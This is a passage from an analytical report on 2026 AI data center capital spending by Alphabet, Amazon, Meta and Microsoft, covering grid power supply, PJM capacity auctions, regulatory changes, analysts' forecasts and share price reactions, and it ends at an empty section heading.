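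Meta's spending also contributes to the cloud companies' growth. It signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google Cloud in 2025, SiliconANGLE reported, and it has agreed to use tens of millions of processor cores at AWS. The Google contract is worth only about $400 million a quarter, or just over 1% of Cloud's revenue. But for the four companies as a group, this revenue is not a return on AI spending, because Meta pays it and still has to earn it back from advertisers.

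## Can the power grid supply the new data centers?

At published cost estimates, $725 billion would pay for 12 to 24 gigawatts of AI data centers. One gigawatt can power about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). American grids had enough power plants for the data centers that opened in 2026. Supply is less certain over the next few years, especially in PJM, the country's largest regional grid. The generation PJM has contracted for from June 2027 is less than its own reliability standard requires.

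### From dollars to gigawatts

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of power used by the servers. Cooling and other overheads raise a site's total demand to about 1.3 times what its servers use, so the cost per gigawatt of total demand is lower, about $30 billion.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, while Nvidia estimated $50 to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suggested that Nvidia's figure was for later, more expensive chips. A newer estimate fits that explanation. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

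| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, whole site | about $30 billion | 24 |
| Bernstein | about $35 billion | 21 |
| Epoch AI, servers only | $44 billion | 16 |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | 15 |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | 12–15 |

The real addition should be smaller, because some of the money goes to warehouses, ordinary computing and sites that won't open for years. A server that replaces an old one adds demand only if it uses more electricity. Leases partly offset this, because when a company rents a building under an operating lease, its capex covers only the equipment inside, so the same money equips more gigawatts of capacity.

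Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data center capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026, with capital spending of about $36 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $725 billion would buy about 20 gigawatts. This is only a rough check, because earlier spending paid for part of what Microsoft opened. The 20 gigawatts would also be spread over several continents, so American grids would have to supply only part of it.

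A data center's annual electricity use depends on how heavily its servers are used. Epoch AI's model of a typical site assumes an average draw of 71% of full power. At that rate, data centers with 20 gigawatts of capacity would use about 124 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and forecast about 945 for 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and forecast 325 to 580 for 2028. The figures for past years are also estimates because nobody meters every data center.

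The agency's forecast implies that data centers' electricity use will grow by an average of about 88 terawatt-hours a year worldwide. The data centers that four companies build with one year's budget could therefore add more than the agency expects from the whole industry in a year. Either the forecast, which was made before the 2026 budgets, is too low, or the companies will add well under 20 gigawatts a year.

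### How a data center gets its power

A developer applies to the local utility and states how much power the site will need and when. Engineers then model the grid with the new demand added, usually at the busiest hour and with a major line or power plant out of service, to see what would overload. The utility builds whatever the study shows is needed, such as a substation, transformers or a high-voltage line. The network must also have enough power plants to supply the site.

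Epoch AI found that large US data center sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A transmission line or power plant can take longer because it needs permits, land and equipment with long delivery times. New power plants also have to wait for their own grid study. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

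The studies take longer than necessary because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever they get power first. A utility can't easily tell which applications are real, and a forecast that counts them all will be too high.

### Why the busiest hour matters

Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. An operator needs enough power plants for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, plus a reserve for breakdowns, even if many of the plants stand idle the rest of the time. Data centers run day and night, so nearly all of their demand adds to the peak.

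A large data center can also destabilize the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. When a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip, a site's protective equipment may switch its servers to batteries and backup generators within a fraction of a second. If many sites do so together, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and its voltage and frequency rise. Power plants can then disconnect to avoid damage, leaving the grid with too little generation. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in northern Virginia disconnected this way after a line fault. Operators kept the system stable, but the sites have grown since.

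The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, requiring action on such losses. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports the alert and a NERC forecast that peak demand will rise 24%, with new data centers as a main cause.

NERC's outlook for summer 2026 was calmer, with no region at high risk, although analysts warned that this was only a reprieve (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). For the winter, NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assesses (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). It also found that supplies had improved, but it still has concerns, partly about gas pipelines and transmission lines in the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel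 constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

Federal regulators were slightly more pessimistic about the same winter. They found more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error because of data center demand, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026).

### The shortfall in PJM's auctions

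PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the data center cluster in northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Large customers can also earn these payments by promising to cut their use when asked, which is called demand response.

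The table combines results from PJM (2026), PJM's summary of the two earlier auctions and Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). The price for 2024/25 comes from the energy training company EUCI. Prices are per megawatt per day, and each year starts in June.

| Year supplied | Price | New supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | none |
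| 2026/27 | $329.17 | nearly 2,700 MW | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 774 MW | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 525 MW | 6,831 MW |

The last three prices all hit a cap that PJM agreed on with state governors and federal regulators. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at nearly $555 and cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

The shortfall for 2028/29 is about 4% of what PJM's standard requires, which allows for a power shortage once in ten years. PJM would still have a reserve of 14.7% above forecast peak demand, compared with a target of 20%, so it expects blackouts to be more likely but not certain.

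High prices have brought in little new supply so far. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than the capped price to be viable. But the cap can't be the only reason, because PJM held the latest auction less than two years before the power is due, which left most developers too little time to build a new plant. The trade group for independent power producers says its members have proposed tens of gigawatts since prices jumped in 2024 but face slow permits and grid studies.

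### How much of the shortfall is real?

Most of the 2028/29 shortfall may disappear before PJM buys new capacity. PJM plans a one-time "backstop" purchase, originally set at about 6,800 megawatts. Jefferies analysts calculated that PJM could need as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

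PJM had already cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 by about 4 gigawatts in January, partly because it had started vetting planned data centers more strictly. The cut reduced the 2027/28 shortfall to about 2.6 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. PJM has also begun comparing utilities' forecasts with measured demand in its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026).

The cuts could mean that some of the data centers existed only on application forms, which would remove part of the problem. They could also mean that real data centers will open later because they can't get connected, which would only postpone the problem. NERC has warned that connection delays make demand harder to forecast. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes without knowing which projects the utilities dropped.

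Utilities have an interest in high forecasts of electricity demand. Some have cited the auction results when asking states for permission to own power plants again, and in *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the R Street Institute expects the lower forecasts to weaken their case.

Long-range forecasts still point to a much larger problem. The January report lowered PJM's demand forecast for 2028 but raised the one for 2036 to 222 gigawatts, about 66 gigawatts more than now. S&P Global (2026) projects a shortfall of 15 gigawatts in PJM by 2030, as old plants close faster than dependable new ones open. The 2036 forecast deserves limited trust, since the one for 2028 changed by several gigawatts within a year, but it would have to be far too high for demand to stop growing.

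### Who pays?

Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38%) of the July capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost. The monitor also attributes to data centers nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions.

A household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand across the grid peaks would pay about $2.60 a month for capacity at the 2024/25 price and about $30 at the latest one. Data centers would account for at most $11 of that $30, and somewhat less because they pay part of the $6.3 billion themselves. Bills vary because utilities buy some power in advance and allocate costs differently. They also include charges for the electricity itself and the wires.

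Other analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that PJM's auction design and models are the main reason residents' bills have risen by about 20%. They estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy will cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the state's utility regulator, opens by attributing higher prices to a combination of growing demand, power plant closures and slow construction of new plants.

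These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The monitor estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centers and with everything else unchanged. If developers could have built plants quickly, the same data centers would have raised prices far less. Each cause increases the effect of the others on prices, so the shares that analysts assign to them can add up to more than 100%. The monitor's estimate is still good evidence that data centers have raised bills in PJM, because the companies knew that new plants were slow to come online when they chose to build there.

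The result may not apply elsewhere. Where a grid has spare power plants and lines, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by paying part of the fixed costs of that equipment.

### New rules for large customers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power markets and long-distance transmission, while states regulate retail sales. Supplying a data center involves both, and much of the argument in 2026 was about the boundary between federal and state authority.

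In October 2025, the energy secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large customers. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to fix their own rules. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. The operators responded on 16 November with proposals that included flexible use, clearer costs and requirements for customers to bring their own capacity. FERC has yet to decide on them.

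The commission has gone furthest on data centers built next to power plants. It ruled in December 2025 that PJM's terms for them were unreasonable, and in June it largely upheld that decision, as The National Law Review reports. PJM must offer these sites new kinds of transmission service, including an interim one that PJM can interrupt. With the interim service, a site could start running before the grid is ready to supply it at all times.

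On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan for data centers because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM's board had proposed the plan in a January letter (PJM, 2026). Data centers that brought new generation with them could have connected faster, while those that didn't would have had to reduce their use first when power ran short. For now, as a last resort in an emergency, operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to make large customers switch to their backup generators.

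FERC largely accepted the plan for the backstop purchase in September but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost. Under the new version, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would start taking bids on 1 March 2027 and sign contracts of up to 15 years. It would charge the companies that supply retail customers according to the growth of large customers in each area.

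That does not bill the data centers themselves, because states decide how a utility passes on its costs. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). In 2025, for example, Ohio's regulator required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a project fails and discourages developers from reserving power they don't expect to need. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to be able to disconnect in an emergency.

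### Power the companies arrange themselves

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs, which explains why the companies will pay extra to get it sooner. In Epoch AI's model, a site with one gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the annual share of its capital costs. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by only 7%, whereas a company with a finished site but no power would waste most of the $8.5 billion.

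The most direct answer is on-site gas plants, which let a site open before its grid connection is ready. But the makers of large turbines have years of orders to fill, and the site needs a pipeline and spare turbines for breakdowns. Winter is also a problem for gas plants, because homes need the most gas for heating on the same cold mornings when power plants need it. Natural gas already makes up 46% of PJM's committed supply.

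Batteries can smooth sudden changes in a data center's demand and carry the site through a short peak. But most grid batteries run for about four hours at full power, which is too short to cover a cold spell that lasts for days.

Nuclear contracts are slow to deliver new power, and some add none. When a technology company buys the output of a reactor that is already running, other customers have to get their power elsewhere, although the contract may keep an old plant from closing. Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. Constellation is restarting one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania under a 2024 contract with Microsoft. It will produce about 835 megawatts, less than the data center capacity Microsoft adds in a single quarter.

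Flexible use, where data centers switch off for some hours of the year, looks cheapest on paper. Based on Epoch AI's figures, leaving a gigawatt of servers idle for 50 hours a year would waste about $50 million. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year at PJM's latest price, so a data center that avoided this charge by switching off for those 50 hours would save money.

The demand response that PJM bought in July, which is customers' commitments to cut their power use when the grid is short, fell by 277 megawatts to 7,365 megawatts even though prices were at the cap. A cloud company that is short of servers loses revenue when it switches them off, while still paying for the equipment, and its customers may have paid for uninterrupted service. It can delay work such as training a model much more easily than answering users' questions. Backup generators could keep everything running,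 but air pollution permits usually limit their hours.

### Has power delayed any of the 2026 spending?

The companies' budgets show little sign of a power shortage. Their combined guidance rose between April and October, and they attributed the changes to component prices, an acquisition, the pace of deliveries and lease accounting. Microsoft also said in April that it had cut the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them to work by nearly 20% in its biggest regions since the start of the year, which would be hard to do if the buildings had no power.

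There is better evidence that power has held back revenue. Nadella said in November 2025 that Microsoft's main problem had shifted from a lack of chips to a lack of powered buildings near enough to put them in, and in April 2026 demand still exceeded the company's available capacity. The one clear delay to 2026 spending, in Microsoft's third-party capacity, could have many causes, including power.

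Capital spending is a poor indicator of a power shortage, because a company pays for much of a site before connecting it to the grid. The sites that opened in 2026 depend on grid connections their developers applied for years earlier, so a shortage of new connections would mostly affect later projects. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, is designed for five gigawatts, and Meta is due to complete the first two gigawatts by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

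A power shortage could show up first as an increase in property that isn't yet in service. Alphabet's total for such property grew quickly in early 2026, but it doesn't separate sites waiting for electricity from those still under construction.

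## How did analysts change their forecasts, and how did shares react?

Within two days of the April results, Bank of America and the investment bank Evercore had raised their forecasts of Big Tech's 2027 capital spending above $1 trillion, according to Briefs' *Wall Street Now Sees Big Tech AI Spending Top $1 Trillion* (2026). Bank of America also forecast $800 to $900 billion for 2026, compared with the $725 billion the four companies planned.

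Most of that gap probably comes from counting more companies, although Briefs presents the estimate as if it covered only the four. In September, the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that the four and Oracle would spend $800 billion in 2026, according to 新浪财经 (2026). The four companies' own guidance then totaled $720 to $745 billion, which leaves roughly $55 to $80 billion for Oracle. Adding Oracle's amount to April's $725 billion gives $780 to $805 billion, about the bottom of Bank of America's range. Adding as much as $88 billion for SpaceX brings the total close to the top. Bank of America may also have expected the four to raise their guidance again, as Alphabet and Amazon did in July.

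### Forecasts for 2027

The table gives the main forecasts in billions of dollars. Goldman Sachs's June figures come from *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think* (Tan, 2026). Morgan Stanley's come from *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (观点网, 2026), *Morgan Stanley's favorite AI stock is 92% exposed* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (Insider Monkey, 2026). JPMorgan's forecast comes from *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (环球网, 2026).

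| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bank of America | probably more than four | 800–900 | over 1,000 |
| April | Evercore | not specified | – | over 1,000 |
| June | Goldman Sachs, base case | US hyperscalers | – | 1,100 |
| June | Goldman Sachs, high case | US hyperscalers | – | 1,400 |
| August | Morgan Stanley | cloud companies worldwide | – | 1,200 |
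| August | S&P Global Ratings | six | – | over 1,300 |
| September | Goldman Sachs | five | 800 | 1,200 |
| October | TrendForce | nine | 957 | over 1,500 |
| October | Morgan Stanley, with leases | hyperscalers and AI cloud providers | about 980 | 1,580 |
| November | Consensus cited by Jefferies | four | – | 1,040 |
| November | Morgan Stanley | eight | – | 1,641 |
| November | JPMorgan | AI spending in general | – | 1,400 |

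TrendForce's nine companies are the four Big Tech companies, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper. Morgan Stanley's November total covers eight companies, according to the Insider Monkey article, although the article's headline says four. Someone who read only the headline would think Morgan Stanley expected the four to spend $600 billion more than the consensus (the average of analysts' published forecasts).

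Morgan Stanley's October total is also larger because it includes $195 billion of data center leases in 2027 that companies leave out of capex in their cash flow statements. Oracle has the largest share, $57.2 billion, followed by Microsoft with $45.3 billion, according to 张 in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. Without the leases, the total is about $1.39 trillion, nearly the same as JPMorgan's.

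Growth rates are easier to compare than totals. The four-company consensus implies spending growth of 41% to 44% over the October guidance. Goldman Sachs expects 54% for its five companies. Morgan Stanley and TrendForce, which had earlier forecast 50%, each expect about 60% for their larger groups. Some of the difference may come from spending growing faster at Oracle and the smaller companies than at the four. If the four also increased their spending by 60%, they would spend about $1.17 trillion, $130 billion more than the consensus.

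These totals only approximate AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from a consensus of $794 billion for the US hyperscalers, adds spending by private and foreign companies, and subtracts spending unrelated to AI. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion is in the United States. The $794 billion consensus therefore understates global AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount.

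### How Goldman Sachs built its June cases

In June, the consensus forecast for 2027 was $920 billion. It implied that growth would slow from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027, according to 龙 (2026) in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Goldman Sachs thought this too cautious and proposed two alternatives.

For the base case, Ryan Hammond's team assumed that additional investment in AI infrastructure would reach 2% to 3% of GDP, as the additional investment in railroads and cars did during those booms. The companies would then spend $1.1 trillion, 45% more than in 2026.

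The bank's other figures give roughly the same result. The June consensus implies capex of about $754 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs put AI investment that year at 1.5% of GDP, or about $485 billion in a $32 trillion US economy, which leaves about $270 billion of other capex. If AI investment rose to 2.5% of a $34 trillion economy in 2027, it would be $850 billion, and adding the same $270 billion would bring total capex to $1.12 trillion. The total would be $950 billion if AI investment were 2% of GDP, and $1.29 trillion if it were 3%.

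The base case therefore depends heavily on which past boom AI resembles. The comparison also gives only the boom's potential size, so investment could reach 2.5% of GDP in 2029 or never reach that level.

The high case is based on how much the companies could afford to spend. It combines the cash they generate with what they could borrow by selling investment-grade bonds, which are issued by borrowers with good credit ratings. The total is $1.4 trillion, 89% more than in 2026.

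This is a limit on funding, so it would be a good forecast only if money were the main constraint. Tan reports that Goldman Sachs's own analysts expected physical bottlenecks to matter more than funding, citing delayed data center projects and shortages of memory, power and labor. They also noted that higher component prices could raise spending without adding computing capacity.

The bank's separate evidence that demand would grow was the combined backlog of Google Cloud and AWS, which had risen from $358 billion to $832 billion in six months. The analysts did not expect supply to catch up with demand before the second half of 2027. By September, the consensus forecast for 2027 had risen to $1.1 trillion, the same as the June base case. Goldman Sachs had by then changed its forecast to $1.2 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

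### How accurate were the forecasts for 2026?

Analysts' forecasts for 2026 capital spending were far too low. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (December 2025) reported a consensus forecast of $527 billion for the hyperscalers, up from $465 billion about two months earlier. The four companies alone had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September 2026. At their recent pace, they would have passed the December full-year forecast in the first week of October.

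The bank's September estimate of $800 billion for five companies is 52% above the December consensus. Analysts had also underestimated growth at the start of both 2024 and 2025, when they expected about 20% and it turned out to be more than 50%.

Goldman Sachs came closer in December, when it used past technology booms to suggest that spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, reaching $727 billion. The four companies announced almost exactly that amount in April. But $727 billion was the bank's upper estimate, and even that now looks too low when Oracle is included.

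Part of the error in analysts' spending forecasts came from higher component prices rather than the amount of equipment the companies planned to buy. If Microsoft's estimate applies to all four companies, higher prices added about $95 billion to their April plans, about a third of the $273 billion difference between the December consensus and the September estimate.

Analysts also seem to rely heavily on what companies have already announced. Microsoft's first figure for 2026 was $38 billion above the average forecast, and even the bottom of Alphabet's July range was above the consensus. Forecasts for 2027 have risen too. The consensus for five companies' combined spending in 2026 and 2027 rose from $1.14 trillion in January to $1.89 trillion by September, according to 赵 (2026), in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. These totals imply a January forecast of roughly $600 billion for 2027 alone, a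 little more than half the forecast for that year implied in September.

Morgan Stanley argues that this is normal, Lichtenberg reports. The bank found that Wall Street underestimated four earlier computing cycles (PCs, the internet, mobile and cloud) by an average of 38%. All four technologies caught on, though, so the average doesn't show how accurate forecasts are when a technology disappoints. Analysts who assume that recent conditions will continue tend to forecast too little while spending accelerates and too much when it starts to slow. Forecasts can also be too high during a boom. Chittum reports that Microsoft's third-quarter capex of $45.2 billion was less than analysts had predicted.

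### When might growth slow?

Several forecasters expect the slowdown in 2028. JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to be growing much more slowly, or hardly at all, by the start of that year. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will fall by about 10% in 2028, 环球网 reports. Entext, a London research firm, expects a slowdown sooner, with growth of about 25% in 2027, about half the rate Goldman Sachs forecasts.

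Morgan Stanley's October figures imply that spending will grow about 14% in 2028, from $1.58 trillion to $1.81 trillion, while its November figures imply growth of only 7%, from $1.641 trillion to $1.760 trillion. In the November report, published after the US midterm elections, the bank warned that new requirements for data center developers could push some construction into 2029. That may explain part of the lower growth forecast, but the two reports may not count the same companies.

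Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race could peak in 2026, or at least pause for a correction, according to 金融界. But Alphabet and Amazon have both said they will spend more in 2027.

Forecasts for later years deserve little weight. For 2030, Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a consensus of about $1.2 trillion, while Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives roughly $2 trillion. The two asset managers probably count different companies, but their 2026 figures ($777 billion and about $1 trillion) are much closer together.

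### April and July: investors wanted to see revenue

Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans on 29 April, but Alphabet's shares rose about 10% and Meta's fell about 8%, according to Briefs. Alphabet reported cloud revenue growth of 63%, above the roughly 48% analysts had expected. Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Mag-7 post-earnings* lists five firms that raised their price targets for Alphabet (the share prices they expected it to reach) to between $405 and $470.

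JPMorgan cut its price target for Meta from $825 to $725 and stopped recommending the shares. Its analysts were encouraged by Meta's advertising growth but thought it would be harder to earn a return on AI beyond advertising. They wanted more clarity about Meta's AI products and thought competition from Google and Amazon was intensifying. Besides the higher spending, TD Cowen cited Meta's revenue forecast for the next quarter as a cause of the fall in Meta's shares. Even the top of the forecast range was only slightly above the consensus. Barclays, however, raised its target to $830 because Meta was growing twice as fast as the digital advertising industry.

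Since 2025, investors had preferred companies that could show a clear link between capital spending and revenue, and had avoided those whose profits were under pressure and whose spending depended on debt. Goldman Sachs found that the average correlation between the large AI spenders' share prices fell from 80% in June 2025 to 20% in December, so the shares had largely stopped moving together.

Big Tech's capex in the July results was higher than expected, yet shares in AI hardware makers around the world fell repeatedly, according to a column by the Chinese research group 锦缎 (2026), *AI算力资本开支估算*. Shares may have fallen because investors already expected more spending than the published consensus, so capex could beat the consensus and still disappoint them. According to 赵, Goldman Sachs said in September that its own, higher forecast was closer to what professional investors expected.

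### October: cloud growth was no longer enough

| Company | Share price move in October | Change in 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | −7% | bottom of range up $5 billion |
| Alphabet | −12.6% | none |
| Microsoft | about +4% after hours | down about $5 billion |
| Amazon | about −7% after hours | none |

Meta's revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts, but its shares fell 7% on 22 October. Phillips notes that the company gave no figure for 2027 and said only that it would "continue investing aggressively". Meta was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, but it announced no plan to sell any.

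Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82 on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* that the company lost nearly $500 billion in market value amid concerns about AI spending. The drop left the shares 19% below their price just before the April results, even though Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown by half in between.

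Spending alone does not explain that day's fall well, because investors already knew about the 2026 plan, the expected increase in 2027 and the previous quarter's negative free cash flow.

The results contained other bad news. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, compared with forecasts of about $3.01, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). Investment losses account for 55 cents of the 89-cent gap. Search revenue grew 12%, but Chittum reports that analysts had expected 15%. Google's Philipp Schindler said that AI Mode, which answers searches with AI, was earning less from advertising and had held back growth, EconoTimes reports. Google did not say by how much.

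The difference between 12% and 15% growth in Search is only about $1.7 billion of quarterly revenue, far too little to explain a $500 billion loss in market value on its own. But Search helps pay for the data centers, so a lasting fall in what Google earns from each search would make the spending plan much harder to afford. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said the quarter's results were real evidence that Alphabet could take the AI lead from Microsoft, but that everything else was a problem.

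Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October after its revenue and earnings missed forecasts. Advertising grew less than analysts expected, and the company's operating profit forecast for the holiday quarter was below their estimates. Demand for its cloud services remained strong.

Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours the day before. Azure had grown 48%, revenue and earnings beat forecasts, and capital spending was lower than analysts expected. Investors may have liked the lower spending, although it was partly due to late deliveries.

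AI shares fell sharply again after the midterm elections in November, this time because investors worried about whether companies could keep building data centers. Morgan Stanley called the fall an overreaction and advised clients to buy, according to 东方财富网's *大摩看好英伟达等科技分区维持资本开支 预测2027年或达1.6万亿美元* (2026).

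## How large is the spending compared with past investment booms

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent 43% of their revenue on capital investment, up from about 28% a year earlier. The capital spending they forecast for the year equals about 2.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP). That share is well above the telecoms boom's peak in 2000 and close to the 25-year average for American railroad building, though one estimate puts the railroads' peak far higher.

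### Capex as a share of revenue

The latest revenue figures used for the table come from Xinhua and Amazon. Amazon's cash capex of $75.9 billion comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Percentages marked "about" are estimates.

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| Amazon | about 20% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | about 38% | about 35% | 54% |
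| Microsoft | 45% | 38% | 49% |
| All four | about 28% | about 30% | 43% |

Microsoft's ratio rose least over the year, partly because a change in its lease accounting in July lowers reported capex. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) reports that about three quarters of its third-quarter capex went on short-lived equipment, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier. Spending on that equipment therefore roughly doubled to $34 billion, while total capex grew 30%.

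Amazon's ratio is the lowest because its retail business brings in a lot of revenue and needs fewer servers. AWS alone had $46 billion of revenue and $51.1 billion of capex in the quarter, or $1.11 of capex for every dollar of revenue. Capex for the whole company was 13% of sales in 2024 and 18% in 2025, based on annual sales from Amazon (2026). It will be about 27% in 2026 if fourth-quarter sales grow 12%, as they did in the third quarter.

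Few large industries invest so much of their revenue. In 2024, capex was roughly 17% of revenue at the US telephone company AT&T, 13% at its rival Verizon, and 8% at the oil company ExxonMobil. Electric utilities come closer; Duke Energy's capex was about 40% of revenue. But regulators normally let a utility recover the cost of approved investments from its customers, and its power lines last for decades. The four technology companies have no such protection, and they spend most of this money on equipment that lasts about six years.

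### Capex from 2020 to 2026

The boom is only three years old. The table shows Vanguard's series for hyperscalers.

| Year | Capex, billions of dollars | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 777 | +87% |

Vanguard doesn't name the companies, but they are probably the four and Oracle. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives the same 2020 figure, $97 billion, for those five. The 2026 forecast is about two thirds of what they spent in the previous six years combined.

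*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a lower total of $381 billion for 2025. Much of the gap is because the paper uses Microsoft's fiscal year, which ended in June.

Amazon's $200 billion plan for 2026 was about three quarters of the $268 billion it spent from 2023 to 2025. Alphabet and Meta each planned to spend close to or more than their totals for those three years. The boom is commonly described as if this were true of every company, as Bloomberg Government wrote in February.

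Some of the latest growth reflects higher prices. Amazon's Andy Jassy said the cost of memory chips was the main reason for raising its plan to $220 billion in July, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

### Why the share of GDP is misleading

The four companies expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, up from 1.3% in 2025. Wachter and Wachter, who include Oracle, calculate that the five companies' capital spending rose from 0.6% of the economy in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, and from 3.3% to 13.7% of US private fixed investment, which covers buildings, equipment and intellectual property such as software.

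The ratios to US GDP compare the companies' worldwide spending with one country's economy. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscalers' capex is in the United States. On that assumption, the four companies' domestic spending is about $510 billion, or 1.6% of US GDP.

Imports reduce the effect on GDP much further. When an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $10 million to investment and subtract $10 million for imports, so GDP stays the same. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) assumes that other countries supply close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction.

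Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment and the rest is for the building and its power supply. On Furman's assumptions, only about $2.9 billion of the $8.2 billion would count toward US output.

Furman also puts US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. This differs from the four companies' share because it covers all American businesses and leaves out spending abroad. It also includes ordinary office computers. Federal Reserve (2026) figures show that US investment in computers and related equipment was already about $144 billion a year in early 2021, so AI can't account for the whole $840 billion.

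### Furman's estimate of the effect on growth

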